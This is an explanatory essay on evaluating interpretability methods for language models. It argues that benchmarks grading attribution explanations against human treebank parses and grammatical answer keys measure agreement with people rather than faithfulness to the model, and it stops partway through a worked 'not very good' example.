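# Should interpretability be judged against human compositional structure or the model's own?

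## What does it mean for a model to compose meaning, and for an explanation to be faithful?

Interpretability is the study of how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Part of the field looks at how language models combine the words of a sentence, meaning which words they join first and what they build out of them. Linguists have long drawn grammatical trees to show how words combine in human language, and some benchmarks now grade an explanation of a model by how well it agrees with those trees. Whether that is a fair test depends on whether the model combines words the way the trees show.

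### One sentence, two trees

Take the sentence *small dogs chase cats happily*. A constituency tree sorts its words into constituents, which are groups of words that a grammar treats as one unit:

```
(S
  (NP small dogs)
  (VP chase
      (NP cats)
      happily))
```

S stands for the whole clause, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. "Small dogs" and "chase cats happily" are constituents here, but "dogs chase" is not, even though the two words are next to each other.

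A dependency tree has no phrases in it. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Dependency Parsing*, a textbook chapter, describe it as a set of directed relations between pairs of words. One word in each pair is the head and the other is its dependent. de Marneffe and Nivre (2019) use the sentence about the dogs as their own illustration, with these relations:

```
chase → dogs      subject
dogs  → small     attribute
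chase → cats      object
chase → happily   adverbial
```

The two trees partly match. Both contain the group "small dogs", which in the dependency tree is "dogs" together with its dependent. But "chase" heads both "dogs" and "cats", so the dependency tree has no unit for the verb phrase "chase cats happily".

A treebank is a large collection of sentences with trees attached. The best-known one for English is the Penn Treebank. Its first phase, from 1989 to 1992, covered more than 4.5 million words of American English, over half of them annotated with phrase structure (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993, *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*). A parser (a program that assigns trees automatically) produced fragments of a tree for each sentence, and annotators corrected the fragments and joined them. The main resource for dependency trees is Universal Dependencies, a community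 project that applies one annotation scheme across many languages. It grew from 10 treebanks in its first release, in January 2015, to 339 treebanks in 186 languages in the November 2025 release (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*). The next release, in May 2026, contains about 2.3 million sentences (Universal Dependencies, 2026).

### The principle of compositionality

Trees matter to the study of meaning because of the principle of compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, revised November 2025) defines it as the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its structure and the meanings of its constituents. The principle has to include structure because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same words but different meanings. Whoever understands one of these sentences also understands the other. Philosophers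 call this link between abilities systematicity, and many of them think compositionality is part of the best explanation for it.

Formal semanticists express the principle as a homomorphism, which is a mapping that preserves structure. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, give a version for trees that split in two at every step:

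m(s) = φ(m(s_l), m(s_r))

Here s is an expression, s_l and s_r are its left and right parts, m assigns meanings, and φ combines two meanings into one. In "small dogs chase cats happily", φ combines the meanings of "small dogs" and "chase cats happily" into the meaning of the whole sentence. The meaning of "small dogs" is itself a combination of the meanings of "small" and "dogs", and so on down to single words.

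Because φ receives only two meanings as input, the equation requires "small dogs" to contribute the same meaning in every sentence that contains it. Murty and colleagues acknowledge that pronouns, idioms and ambiguous words don't meet this requirement. Semanticists often respond by making meanings richer. For example, "the queen of Holland" refers to different people at different times, so Janssen, in *Compositionality*, treats its meaning as a function from times to people, and that function stays the same in every sentence.

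Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, uses a more general definition, in which each grammatical rule may have its own combining function, and derives a test from it. Under a mild assumption about which combinations are grammatical, a system of meanings is compositional exactly when swapping a part for a synonym never changes the meaning of the whole. To refute compositionality, someone has to find two synonyms whose exchange does change it. Belief reports are a familiar candidate, since John may believe one of two sentences with the same meaning and not the other.

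This does not settle what the parts are. The equation needs two parts at each step, but the verb phrase in the tree above has three ("chase", "cats" and "happily"), so someone has to decide whether "chase" joins "cats" first. Janssen makes the same point with "Mary does not cry", which has two parts under one set of grammatical rules ("Mary" and "does not cry") and three under another.

Linguists have evidence for how words group into constituents. In "the boy believed the book fell", a speaker can move "the book fell" to the front and get acceptable English, "the book fell, the boy believed". The same three words occur in "the boy who put the note in the book fell", but moving them there produces nonsense, which suggests that they form a constituent only in the first sentence. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that how much such tests prove depends on the background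 syntactic theory. Annotation schemes also differ on basic matters. In "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", Penn Treebank annotators would label "through Denver" a prepositional phrase, named after its preposition, while Jurafsky and Martin's dependency parse treats the preposition as a dependent of "Denver".

The principle of compositionality rules out very little until someone specifies the syntax. Groenendijk and Stokhof (2005), in *Why compositionality?*, quote the linguist Barbara Partee, who held that if syntax is free enough and meanings are rich enough, "there seems no doubt that natural languages can be described compositionally." Janssen, in a chapter with an appendix by Partee, concludes that compositionality is a rule for designing a theory of language, not a testable claim about languages. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) take the same position in *Behavioural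 vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, a survey of how researchers test neural networks.

Westerståhl shows how cheap the trivial version is. Take any assignment of meanings m, however irregular, and replace each meaning with a pair:

m′(a) = ⟨a, m(a)⟩

Each new meaning contains the expression itself, so no two expressions share a meaning. Since there are no synonyms to swap, m′ cannot fail the substitution test and is therefore compositional. Westerståhl uses this to deflate more elaborate proofs that any semantics can be made compositional. In Westerståhl's view, such proofs are of no interest to semanticists, because the question of compositionality only arises once there is a given structure for the meanings to respect.

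Much the same trick works for neural networks, which represent words and phrases as vectors (lists of numbers). Suppose a network gives every phrase its own distinct vector when it processes the phrase alone. Then some φ satisfies the equation for any tree, even one that joins "dogs" to "chase" first. Each pair of vectors identifies a pair of phrases, so φ could be an enormous lookup table. Calling a network compositional is therefore informative only if we also limit the tree, the vectors or how complicated φ may be.

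### Trees and transformers

A tree-structured network combines word vectors by following a tree that someone has to supply. At every node, it applies the same small neural network to the vectors of the two parts. This is the equation above, with vectors for meanings and a trained function for φ. The vector for "small dogs" is the same in every sentence because it depends only on those two words.

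Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, work differently. They also start with one vector for each word or piece of a word, but they pass all the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, every position takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, and the network computes the weights afresh for each input. In a model that writes text from left to right, a position can draw on itself and any earlier position, but not on later ones. Information from "small" can therefore reach the position of "happily" directly, without passing through a vector for "small dogs" or any other phrase.

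The transformer architecture does not impose a tree, but a transformer could learn to compute in a treelike way if training produced weights that kept each phrase separate until it was complete. Murty and colleagues developed their method to measure how far this happens. Any such tree would be a result of training and need not match the one in a treebank.

### Attribution, interaction and probes

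Feature attribution scores each input word for its contribution to an output. Suppose a model rates film reviews, with positive numbers for praise. A researcher gives it the phrase "not good", then versions with one or both words replaced by a neutral filler, called the baseline. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Words left in place | Model's score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "good" only | +3 |
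| "not" only | −1 |
| both | −2 |

One simple attribution method removes a word from the full phrase and records the change in the score. Removing "not" moves the score from −2 to +3, so "not" contributed −5. Removing "good" moves it from −2 to −1, so "good" contributed −1. Researchers usually display these numbers as a heat map, with stronger colours on words with larger contributions, whether positive or negative.

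Feature interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several features and the sum of their separate effects. For example, if "good" alone contributes +3 and "not" alone contributes −1, their separate effects sum to +2. If together they contribute −2, the interaction is −4. A heat-map can't show this interaction because it scores each word separately. Interaction comes closer to composition than attribution does, because a nonzero value means that the model did something with the pair that it did not do with either word alone. But this doesn't show that the model treats the pair as a constituent, since words in different phrases can also interact.

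A probe is a small second model that researchers train to predict some property from the first model's activations, the vectors it computes internally. Murty and colleagues, for instance, trained a one-layer probe to produce a sentence's parse tree from a transformer's output vectors, and scored it by how well its brackets matched the correct ones on sentences it had not seen. Applied to the example sentence, a good probe would recover the group "small dogs". That would show that the activations contain enough information to reconstruct the group, but not that the model uses that information.

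### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about evaluation, distinguishes two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each of a model's decisions. These justifications will tend to sound right, but nothing ties them to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this dangerous when people rely on the explanation for high-stakes decisions. For example, a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend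 may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than with none.

They conclude from this distinction that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, or supply correct explanations to grade it against, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They can report whether an explanation makes sense to them, but that measures its plausibility. The argument holds best for large trained networks, since someone who builds a tiny model by hand knows how it works and can check an explanation against that knowledge.

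Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out judging explanations against gold labels, the answers people have marked as correct. An explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a comparison with correct answers brings in people's expectations of what the model should do.

Even practical usefulness is a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, and their results would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its decisions.

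They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than keep proving that one method after another falls short of perfect faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model does.

### What an annotated parse is evidence of

A treebank's parse tree records how annotators analysed a sentence, under conventions that they had to settle somehow. The annotators never see a language model's explanation, so the tree is not a judgement of one. Marcus and colleagues call their choice of phrase labels highly pragmatic, and some of the structure reflects what annotators could do quickly and consistently. Annotators had trouble telling a verb's arguments, such as "cats" in the example, from its optional modifiers, such as "happily". When the project let them ignore the distinction in unclear cases, they worked faster by roughly 150 to 200 words an hour, and the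 project stopped requiring the distinction. This is why the verb phrase in the first tree is flat, although many grammars would make "chase cats" a unit of its own.

Some of the annotators' choices had no right answer. One sentence in the corpus mentions "a boatload of samurai warriors blown ashore 375 years ago". The phrase "blown ashore 375 years ago" can describe either the boatload or the warriors, and the meaning is the same. The annotators attached it to the warriors and added a mark to show that the other reading was possible.

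These decisions about English are sensible for a treebank, but a model trained decades later may not follow them. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a model combines "chase" and "cats" before adding "happily". The flat tree has no such group, so a strict comparison would count the explanation as wrong even if the model did combine the words that way. Murty and colleagues worry more generally that methods relying on annotated trees will miss a model that is thoroughly treelike under a different theory of syntax.

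A benchmark that treats the annotated tree as the right answer about a model therefore assumes that the model combines the words of a sentence in the way the tree groups them. This is plausible, since language models learn from text that people wrote and the trees describe real regularities in such text. But treebanks contain no evidence about how the model combines words. If it combines them differently, the benchmark can penalize an explanation for describing the model accurately.

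## How do benchmarks score explanations against human phrase structure?

To grade explanations against human phrase structure, researchers need sentences in which people have already judged each phrase. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank provides such sentences from film reviews, each with a parse tree in which people have rated every phrase from very negative to very positive. An attribution method does well if it gives high scores to phrases people rated positive and low scores to phrases they rated negative.

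### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) started with 10,662 review snippets from the website Rotten Tomatoes. An automatic parser set the phrase boundaries. It also split some snippets, which left 11,855 sentences with 215,154 distinct phrases. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then rated each phrase on a 25-position slider that started at neutral.

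Socher and colleagues showed the workers each phrase in isolation, drawn at random from the whole collection, so that the rest of the sentence would not influence the rating. A worker rating "good" could not know whether "not" had come before it. Most short phrases were rated neutral, and strong sentiment tended to build up in longer ones.

Rating phrases in isolation suited the original purpose of training tree-structured networks, because these networks give a phrase the same vector in every sentence. The best network in the 2013 study chose the correct rating out of five for 80.7% of all phrases. The annotated tree is also that network's own structure, but the later benchmarks apply the same labels to networks that receive no tree.

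### Contextual decomposition

One of the first methods to use the labels this way was contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed for LSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory vector forward:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

Here c_t is the memory after word t, and g_t is the new content from that word. The gates f_t and i_t contain numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The network then computes an output vector h_t from the memory.

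Contextual decomposition asks how much of the final output comes from a chosen phrase alone. It splits every output vector into two parts:

h_t = β_t + γ_t

The first part, β, holds what comes only from the phrase, and γ holds everything that involves other words. Both start at zero, and the method updates them as the LSTM processes each word.

Multiplication is fairly easy to split. If both factors are sums, the product (β + γ)(β′ + γ′) has four terms. The term ββ′ involves only the phrase, so it counts toward β. The other three involve outside words, so they count toward γ.

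The curved functions inside the network are harder, because tanh(a + b) is not tanh(a) + tanh(b). Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which the inputs could arrive. With two inputs, the share of a is:

½[tanh(a) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(a + b) − tanh(b)]

If a and b are both 1, each gets a share of about 0.48, and the shares add up to tanh(2), or about 0.96. At the end of the sentence, the method applies the network's final layer to β, and the result is the phrase's score.

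*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, describes the decomposition as an approximation that cannot compute a word's exact impact, because the contributions of different words combine nonlinearly.

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on the treebank by looking for reviews that contain a long phrase of the opposite sentiment. One begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and ends as a complaint about the actress's choice of roles. They expected a good method to give most positive phrases positive scores and most negative phrases negative scores. They measured the separation between the two groups on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, compared with 0.61 for the simple gradient method, 0.58 for leaving out one word at a time, and 0.33 for integrated gradients, a more elaborate gradient method.

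Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a failure and object that older methods mix information about the whole document into each phrase's score. This objection is fair if the LSTM registers the phrase as positive and then overrides it. But the LSTM may already have reduced the phrase's positive weight because of the rest of the review, in which case a score that reflects the whole document could be accurate. The labels can't be used to distinguish these cases because they record how people read the phrase on its own. The LSTM classified 87.2% of the reviews correctly, but this doesn't show how it handled each phrase.

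They also used the tree to study negation. They searched for phrases whose first part contains a word such as "not" and whose second part has a clear sentiment, as in "isn't a bad film". They then subtracted the scores of the two parts from the score of the whole phrase to get a feature interaction. These interactions clearly separated negated praise from negated criticism. This comes closer to testing composition than the other test, although the tree still determines which two parts are compared.

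### Sampling and Occlusion

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) argues that contextual decomposition does not isolate the phrase as well as it should. In the formula for tanh, the share of a depends on b, and would rise from 0.48 to 0.76 if b were 0 instead of 1. A phrase's score can therefore change when the words around it change, even though β is supposed to hold only the phrase's own contribution.

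They propose two requirements for explanations that assign scores to phrases. The first is non-additivity: a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores. The second is context independence, meaning that a phrase p should get the same score in any two sentences x and x̃ that contain it:

φ(p, x) = φ(p, x̃)

The second requirement follows from their interest in feature interactions between phrases. To measure one, Jin and colleagues first need a score for each phrase on its own, which they define as follows:

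φ(p) = E[ s(x) − s(x∖p) | x contains p ]

Here s is the model's output score, x∖p is the sentence with the phrase masked, and E is an average over the sentences that contain the phrase. The importance of a phrase is the average change in the output when the phrase is masked.

Most long phrases occur only once or twice in a dataset, so there are not enough real sentences to average over. The Sampling and Occlusion method makes up new surroundings instead. It takes these steps:

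1. Remove the words next to the phrase (ten of them in the main experiments).
2. Let a small language model, trained on the same dataset, fill the gap with likely words, and repeat this 20 times.
3. For each version, record the model's output with the phrase present and again with meaningless padding in its place.
4. Average the differences.

The "not good" example from the previous section shows what this changes. The numbers are again invented.

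| Text | Score with "good" | Score without "good" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" (the actual text) | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| "very good" (sampled) | +5 | +1 | +4 |
| "quite good" (sampled) | +3 | 0 | +3 |

Plain occlusion uses only the first row and gives "good" a score of −1. Sampling and Occlusion averages the other two rows and gives it +3.5. A person who saw "good" on its own would also call it positive, so the second score agrees with the treebank. But the first score is correct for the text being explained, where removing "good" made the output less negative.

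### Phrase ρ

Jin and colleagues compare methods using phrase ρ, the Pearson correlation between a method's scores and the human ratings for every phrase in the treebank's trees. It is 1 if the scores and ratings rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. They did not train their models on the phrase ratings.

They tested an LSTM and BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. These are some of the results.

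| Method | Phrase ρ on BERT | Phrase ρ on the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.66 | 0.565 |
| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.540 |
| Feeding in the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.559 |
| Plain occlusion | 0.41 | 0.490 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.473 |

Sampling and Occlusion comes first in both columns of this table. (On the LSTM, a version of contextual decomposition that also samples the surroundings is ahead by 0.002.) But two other rows raise doubts about what phrase ρ measures.

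GradSHAP is an additive method, so it lacks the first of the two properties that Jin and colleagues require and cannot represent an interaction between "not" and "good". It still reaches a phrase ρ of 0.60 on BERT, about twice the value for contextual decomposition. Evidently a method can do well on phrase ρ by scoring individual words sensibly and adding the scores. Many phrases in film reviews are positive simply because they contain a positive word.

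The third row is also surprising. This method is supposed to explain a sentence, but it gives the model only the phrase and takes the output as the phrase's importance. On the LSTM, it still almost ties with Sampling and Occlusion and beats GradSHAP, plain occlusion and contextual decomposition. On BERT it does worse, but still beats plain occlusion and contextual decomposition.

This fits how the ratings were collected. The workers rated each phrase without seeing its sentence, and the model also lacks that context when it receives the phrase alone. Sampling and Occlusion approximates this condition by averaging out the effect of nearby words. Its score assumes that a phrase has a sentiment of its own, as Socher and colleagues did when collecting their data. Phrase ρ may therefore favour the method by design.

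Jin and colleagues also varied how many neighbouring words they replaced. On BERT, phrase ρ rose as the number grew and then levelled off. They take this as support for their view that distant words seldom interact. But the same rise would occur if removing context simply brought the scores closer to ratings that people gave without context.

Sampling and Occlusion still measures real changes in the model's output, and its average over contexts is a reasonable measure of how a model usually responds to a phrase. Jin and colleagues say that context independence turns their task into one of global explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour. The average can mislead a reader who takes it as an account of one particular sentence, where the model may have combined the words differently. Researchers can separately and directly measure whether a model keeps a phrase stable across contexts.

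It is also unknown what phrase ρ a perfectly faithful method would score on a given model. If BERT treats phrases differently from people, that score would be below 1. A method that scores 0.66 could be more faithful to BERT than one that scores 0.60, or it could match people's treatment of phrases more closely than BERT does.

Jin and colleagues ran a second test in which people ranked visualizations by how much each would make them trust the model. For BERT, the visualizations placed the scores on the sentence's parse tree. Participants ranked Sampling and Occlusion significantly higher than GradSHAP (p < 0.001) and an extension of contextual decomposition (p < 0.05). In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, a trust ranking measures plausibility and not faithfulness, so this result is not independent support for the method.

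### Agreement between subject and verb

Grammar seems to provide firmer answers than sentiment ratings, which are subjective. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb is singular because its subject, "link", is singular. If a model predicts a singular verb, a good explanation should presumably point to "link".

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (2018), Poerner, Roth and Schütze used subject-verb agreement to test explanation methods. They trained four kinds of recurrent network to read the words before a verb in a Wikipedia sentence and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. When the prediction was correct, an explanation method earned a point if it scored the subject highest. A more lenient version accepted any noun that was singular or plural, as predicted for the verb. Because taggers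 and parsers can supply the answers automatically, the team could test on about 1.4 million sentences.

The two best methods, LRP and DeepLIFT, trace the output back through the network layer by layer. They picked the subject in 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the network. Random choice would have succeeded in 27% of cases, and always choosing the word just before the verb would have succeeded in about 66%.

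Poerner and colleagues say that a good explanation method should reflect what the model attends to, not necessarily what people consider relevant. For example, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A model would probably learn to associate the name with electronics, but the person who marked the relevant words did not mark it. A benchmark based on grammar avoids this problem only if the model uses the subject to predict the verb. The best argument that it does is that the networks were very accurate, which is hard to achieve in sentences with several nouns without tracking the subject.

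Their data include an exception. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb will be plural, but a method that highlights it gets no point in either version of the test. Poerner and colleagues conclude that the absolute scores need "a grain of salt" but that comparisons between methods remain valid. This holds if the exceptions affect all methods alike, but a method that is better than the others at detecting clues such as "few" will lose more points and be underrated. The gap between 90% and 27% is too large to explain this way, but a gap of two or three points might not be.

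The agreement test did reveal a real weakness in LIMSSE, a method the team had invented. LIMSSE did best on their other test, which used documents stitched together from different sources. On the agreement test, even its better versions found the subject in only 62% to 67% of cases, no better than choosing the last word. LIMSSE learns from fragments of up to six words, so it cannot detect a link between words that are further apart. The low score is convincing here because its cause does not depend on grammar.

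LRP picked a noun with the predicted number in 91% to 95% of cases when the network predicted the right number, but in only 52% to 63% when it predicted the wrong one. LRP may work less well on mistakes, or the networks may have made those mistakes because they relied on something other than a noun. In the second case, the explanations could be accurate and the benchmark's expected answers wrong.

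### Cues and attractors

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, extend the agreement test to larger networks, including a 16-layer transformer. They divide the nouns before a verb into cues, which match the verb in number, and attractors, which do not. If the model predicts the correct form, an explanation passes when its highest-scoring cue outranks its highest-scoring attractor. If the model predicts the wrong form, the order should be reversed. They apply the same test to pronoun gender. Two of their four test sets consist of template sentences, and the other two come from existing annotated collections, including the Penn Treebank.

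They saw a problem with testing ordinary word prediction, which involves choosing both a verb and its form. After "At the polling station people", a model might predict "vote". The plural subject "people" helps to explain the verb's form, but "polling station" explains why the verb is "vote" and not "sing". To test only the form, they replaced the model's last layer with a probe that predicts "singular" or "plural". This makes the answer key more appropriate, but the explanation now partly describes the probe.

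Ding and Koehn call the result a measure of plausibility, and they test faithfulness separately. One of their faithfulness tests swaps nouns for similar ones, such as "nun" for "woman" and "son" for "boy", and checks whether the pattern of scores stays the same. The test assumes that the model handles both sentences alike, but nobody has to say which word ought to matter.

The two kinds of test can rank methods differently. On the LSTM, for sentences such as "the consultant that loves the parents", the results were:

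| Method | Plausibility (share of cases passed) | Consistency after swapping nouns (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.70 to 0.74 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, scored better against the grammatical answers but was much less stable when the nouns changed. On the transformer, it did better on both tests, so the two tests do not conflict for every model.

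An explanation's score can depend on exactly how a benchmark defines a correct answer, as one of Ding and Koehn's examples shows. A smaller transformer, trained to imitate the large one, read a sentence that began "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery" and correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but all three attribution methods gave the highest score to "recovery". Ding and Koehn observe that this contradicts a common assumption in work with probes, that a model relies on the grammatical cue whenever its answer is right. The explanations pass under their rule because "recovery" is also singular, but they would fail under the stricter rule of Poerner and colleagues. The methods' agreement does not prove that the model relied on "recovery", since all three use gradients and may share the same errors. But if the model did rely on it, as it may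 well have, the stricter rule would reject three accurate explanations.

### Evidence words in minimal pairs

BLiMP is a different source of answers. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs in English. For instance, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is acceptable, but "Many teenagers were helping herself" is not, because "teenagers" rules out "herself".

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, used BLiMP to test a new method that explains why a model predicted "themselves" instead of "herself", whereas ordinary attribution methods explain only why it predicted "themselves". The contrastive method scores each word's effect on the difference between the two predictions. This should highlight the words that matter for grammar and cancel out those that merely make some pronoun likely.

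They chose five grammatical phenomena and wrote a rule for each that finds the evidence word, usually using an automatic parser. One of their measures, the mean reciprocal rank, ranks the words in each sentence by score and assigns 1 if the evidence word comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, then averages these values over all sentences. These are some results for GPT-2, a transformer from 2019.

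| Grammatical test | Random scores | Gradient × input | Contrastive gradient × input | Contrastive erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "themselves" or "herself" | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| "this mouse" or "this mice", no adjective | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| "those lucky guys" or "those lucky guy" | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

On average across all the tests, contrastive explanations agree better with the evidence words than ordinary ones do. The random scores are high because the sentences are short, with few words to choose from.

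In the middle row, gradient × input, an ordinary attribution method, reaches 0.98, while both contrastive methods do much worse. The evidence word ("this") stands directly before the noun in these sentences, and Yin and Neubig report that gradient × input usually ranks the word just before the prediction highest, whatever that word is. When an adjective separates the two words, as in the last row, the method's score falls below chance. The near-perfect result therefore probably reflects the word's position and is little evidence of whether the method can detect agreement.

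One of the rules is open to question. BLiMP pairs the acceptable "Even these trucks have often slowed" with the unacceptable "Even these trucks have ever slowed". Yin and Neubig note that "ever" generally needs a word like "not" before it, yet their rule marks "even" as the evidence. By their account, the second sentence is unacceptable because a word is missing, and an attribution method can only highlight words that are present.

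Yin and Neubig say openly that they test whether explanations find the evidence they believe "a priori" should matter to the model. They also ran an experiment that does not rely on this belief. Ten graduate students saw the start of a sentence and guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The improvement is small, but it supports contrastive explanations.

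### The right phrase but the wrong word

To pass any of the grammatical tests, a method must find a particular word. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, suggest that this requirement may be too strict. They applied six attribution methods to a small transformer that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the four words that each method scored highest.

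The methods tended to select different kinds of words. For three of them, about a tenth of the selections were punctuation. Two methods sometimes selected the same phrase but different words within it. Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 noun phrases, such as "the ships", that two gradient methods had both identified. One method almost always selected the noun. In nearly half of those cases, the other selected the determiner ("the"). Under a test that accepts only the noun, the determiner would count as an error, even though the second method had found the right part of the sentence.

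Kamp and colleagues therefore propose comparing methods by whole phrases, identified with an automatic parser. Average agreement between methods then rises from 0.61 to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 means no overlap. However, larger units also make chance agreement more likely. When they shuffled each method's scores at random, agreement between the shuffled and original scores was 0.08 or 0.09 higher for phrases than for words, about the same as the increase in real agreement. The averages are thus weak evidence that the methods tend to give high scores to the same phrases, and the noun-phrase example is more persuasive.

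Scoring by phrases would make a benchmark more forgiving but also more dependent on the parser, because the parser would decide which words count as one unit. Kamp and colleagues caution that models often rely on shortcuts instead of the patterns people use.

### Continued use

Published studies have used answers of this kind from 2018 to at least November 2024. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies Yin and Neubig's rules to six models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families. Other studies compare feature interactions with artificial grammars or dependency trees. These examples are not enough to establish how common the practice is.

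Benchmarks can also use human annotation without treating it as a test of faithfulness. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) scores explanations separately for agreement with human annotation and for faithfulness. It measures faithfulness in two ways, by removing the highlighted words and by keeping only those words. Its phrases come from an algorithm that groups words that interact strongly in the model's own attribution scores, rather than from a parser. The paper reports a trade-off between agreement with human annotation and one of the two faithfulness measures, especially for explanations made of phrases.

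By contrast, *NormXLogit* (November 2024), which proposes a new attribution method, reuses the BLiMP evidence words as what it calls the ground truth. It describes the comparison as a test of both faithfulness and plausibility. Yin and Neubig had presented the same words only as evidence that Yin and Neubig expected to matter.

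## Does a high score show that the explanation is faithful?

A score against human phrase structure measures how well an explanation matches a human annotation, whereas faithfulness is how well it matches the model. The score measures faithfulness only to the extent that the model and the annotation agree, and it doesn't measure that agreement.

### Four cases

For any phrase, the model may or may not group the words as the annotators did, and the explanation may or may not describe the model correctly.

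| | Explanation matches the model | Explanation does not match the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model matches the annotation** | High score, deserved | Low score, deserved |
| **Model departs from the annotation** | Low score, although the explanation is faithful | High score if the explanation happens to match the annotation, low score if it matches neither |

The benchmark works as intended in the top row, but in the bottom row every faithful explanation fails, so any explanation that passes is wrong about the model.

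Some simple arithmetic shows what this does to a ranking of methods. A three-word phrase has only two possible binary trees. Let m be the share of phrases that the model groups as the annotators did, and let f be the share that the explanation groups as the model does. If the explanation makes errors equally often in both rows of the table, its expected score is:

score = f·m + (1 − f)(1 − m)

The second term covers phrases where two disagreements cancel out. If the model always follows the annotation, m is 1 and the score equals f, which is what a benchmark should measure. If m is 0.7, a perfectly faithful method scores 0.70 and a method that is right 80% of the time scores 0.62. The order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.08. At m = 0.5 all methods score 0.50, and below that more faithful methods score lower. A method that copies the annotators' parse scores 1.00 whatever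 m is, because all its errors fall where the model departs from the annotation.

Attribution methods that use gradients or remove words never see the human annotation, so any similarity to it presumably comes from the model. For this reason, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) concede in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that agreement with people is some evidence of faithfulness. However, they deny that disagreement can refute an explanation, because models often rely on correlations that no person would use. They criticize, among others, a comparison by Murdoch and colleagues, who preferred contextual decomposition because it was the only method that marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative in "used to be my favorite".

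Ju and colleagues trained BERT on a multiple-choice reading test to show how much a model's reasoning can differ from a human's. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. When they deleted the questions, leaving only the passage and the possible answers, the model chose the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases. A person marking the important words would surely mark some in the question, but a faithful explanation of this model might often leave the question out. The experiment shows that the model often didn't need the question, but the model may still have used it when it was there, since it may have had two ways to reach the same answer, each sufficient on its own.

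Their concession also doesn't cover cases where an explanation resembles the annotation for reasons that have little to do with how the model composes meaning. For instance, part of Sampling and Occlusion's high phrase ρ may come from hiding each phrase's context.

### "Not very good" in two models

The phrase "not very good" is short enough to work through completely. Let n, v and g equal 1 when "not", "very" and "good" are present, and 0 when a neutral filler takes their place. Here are two invented models:

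Model A: g(1 + v)(1 − 2n)

Model B: g(1 + v)(1 − 2n) − 1.5nv(1 − g)

In model A, "very" doubles the score of "good" and "not" reverses its sign. Model B does the same, but also subtracts 1.5 when "not" and "very" appear without "good".

| Words present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 1 |
| "very good" | 2 | 2 |
| "not good" | −1 | −1 |
| "not very good" | −2 | −2 |
| "not very" | 0 | −1.5 |

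Both models give 0 to "not" alone, "very" alone and no words at all. They differ only on the fragment "not very".

With the third word absent throughout, the adjacent pairs have these interactions (the score with both words, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither):

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
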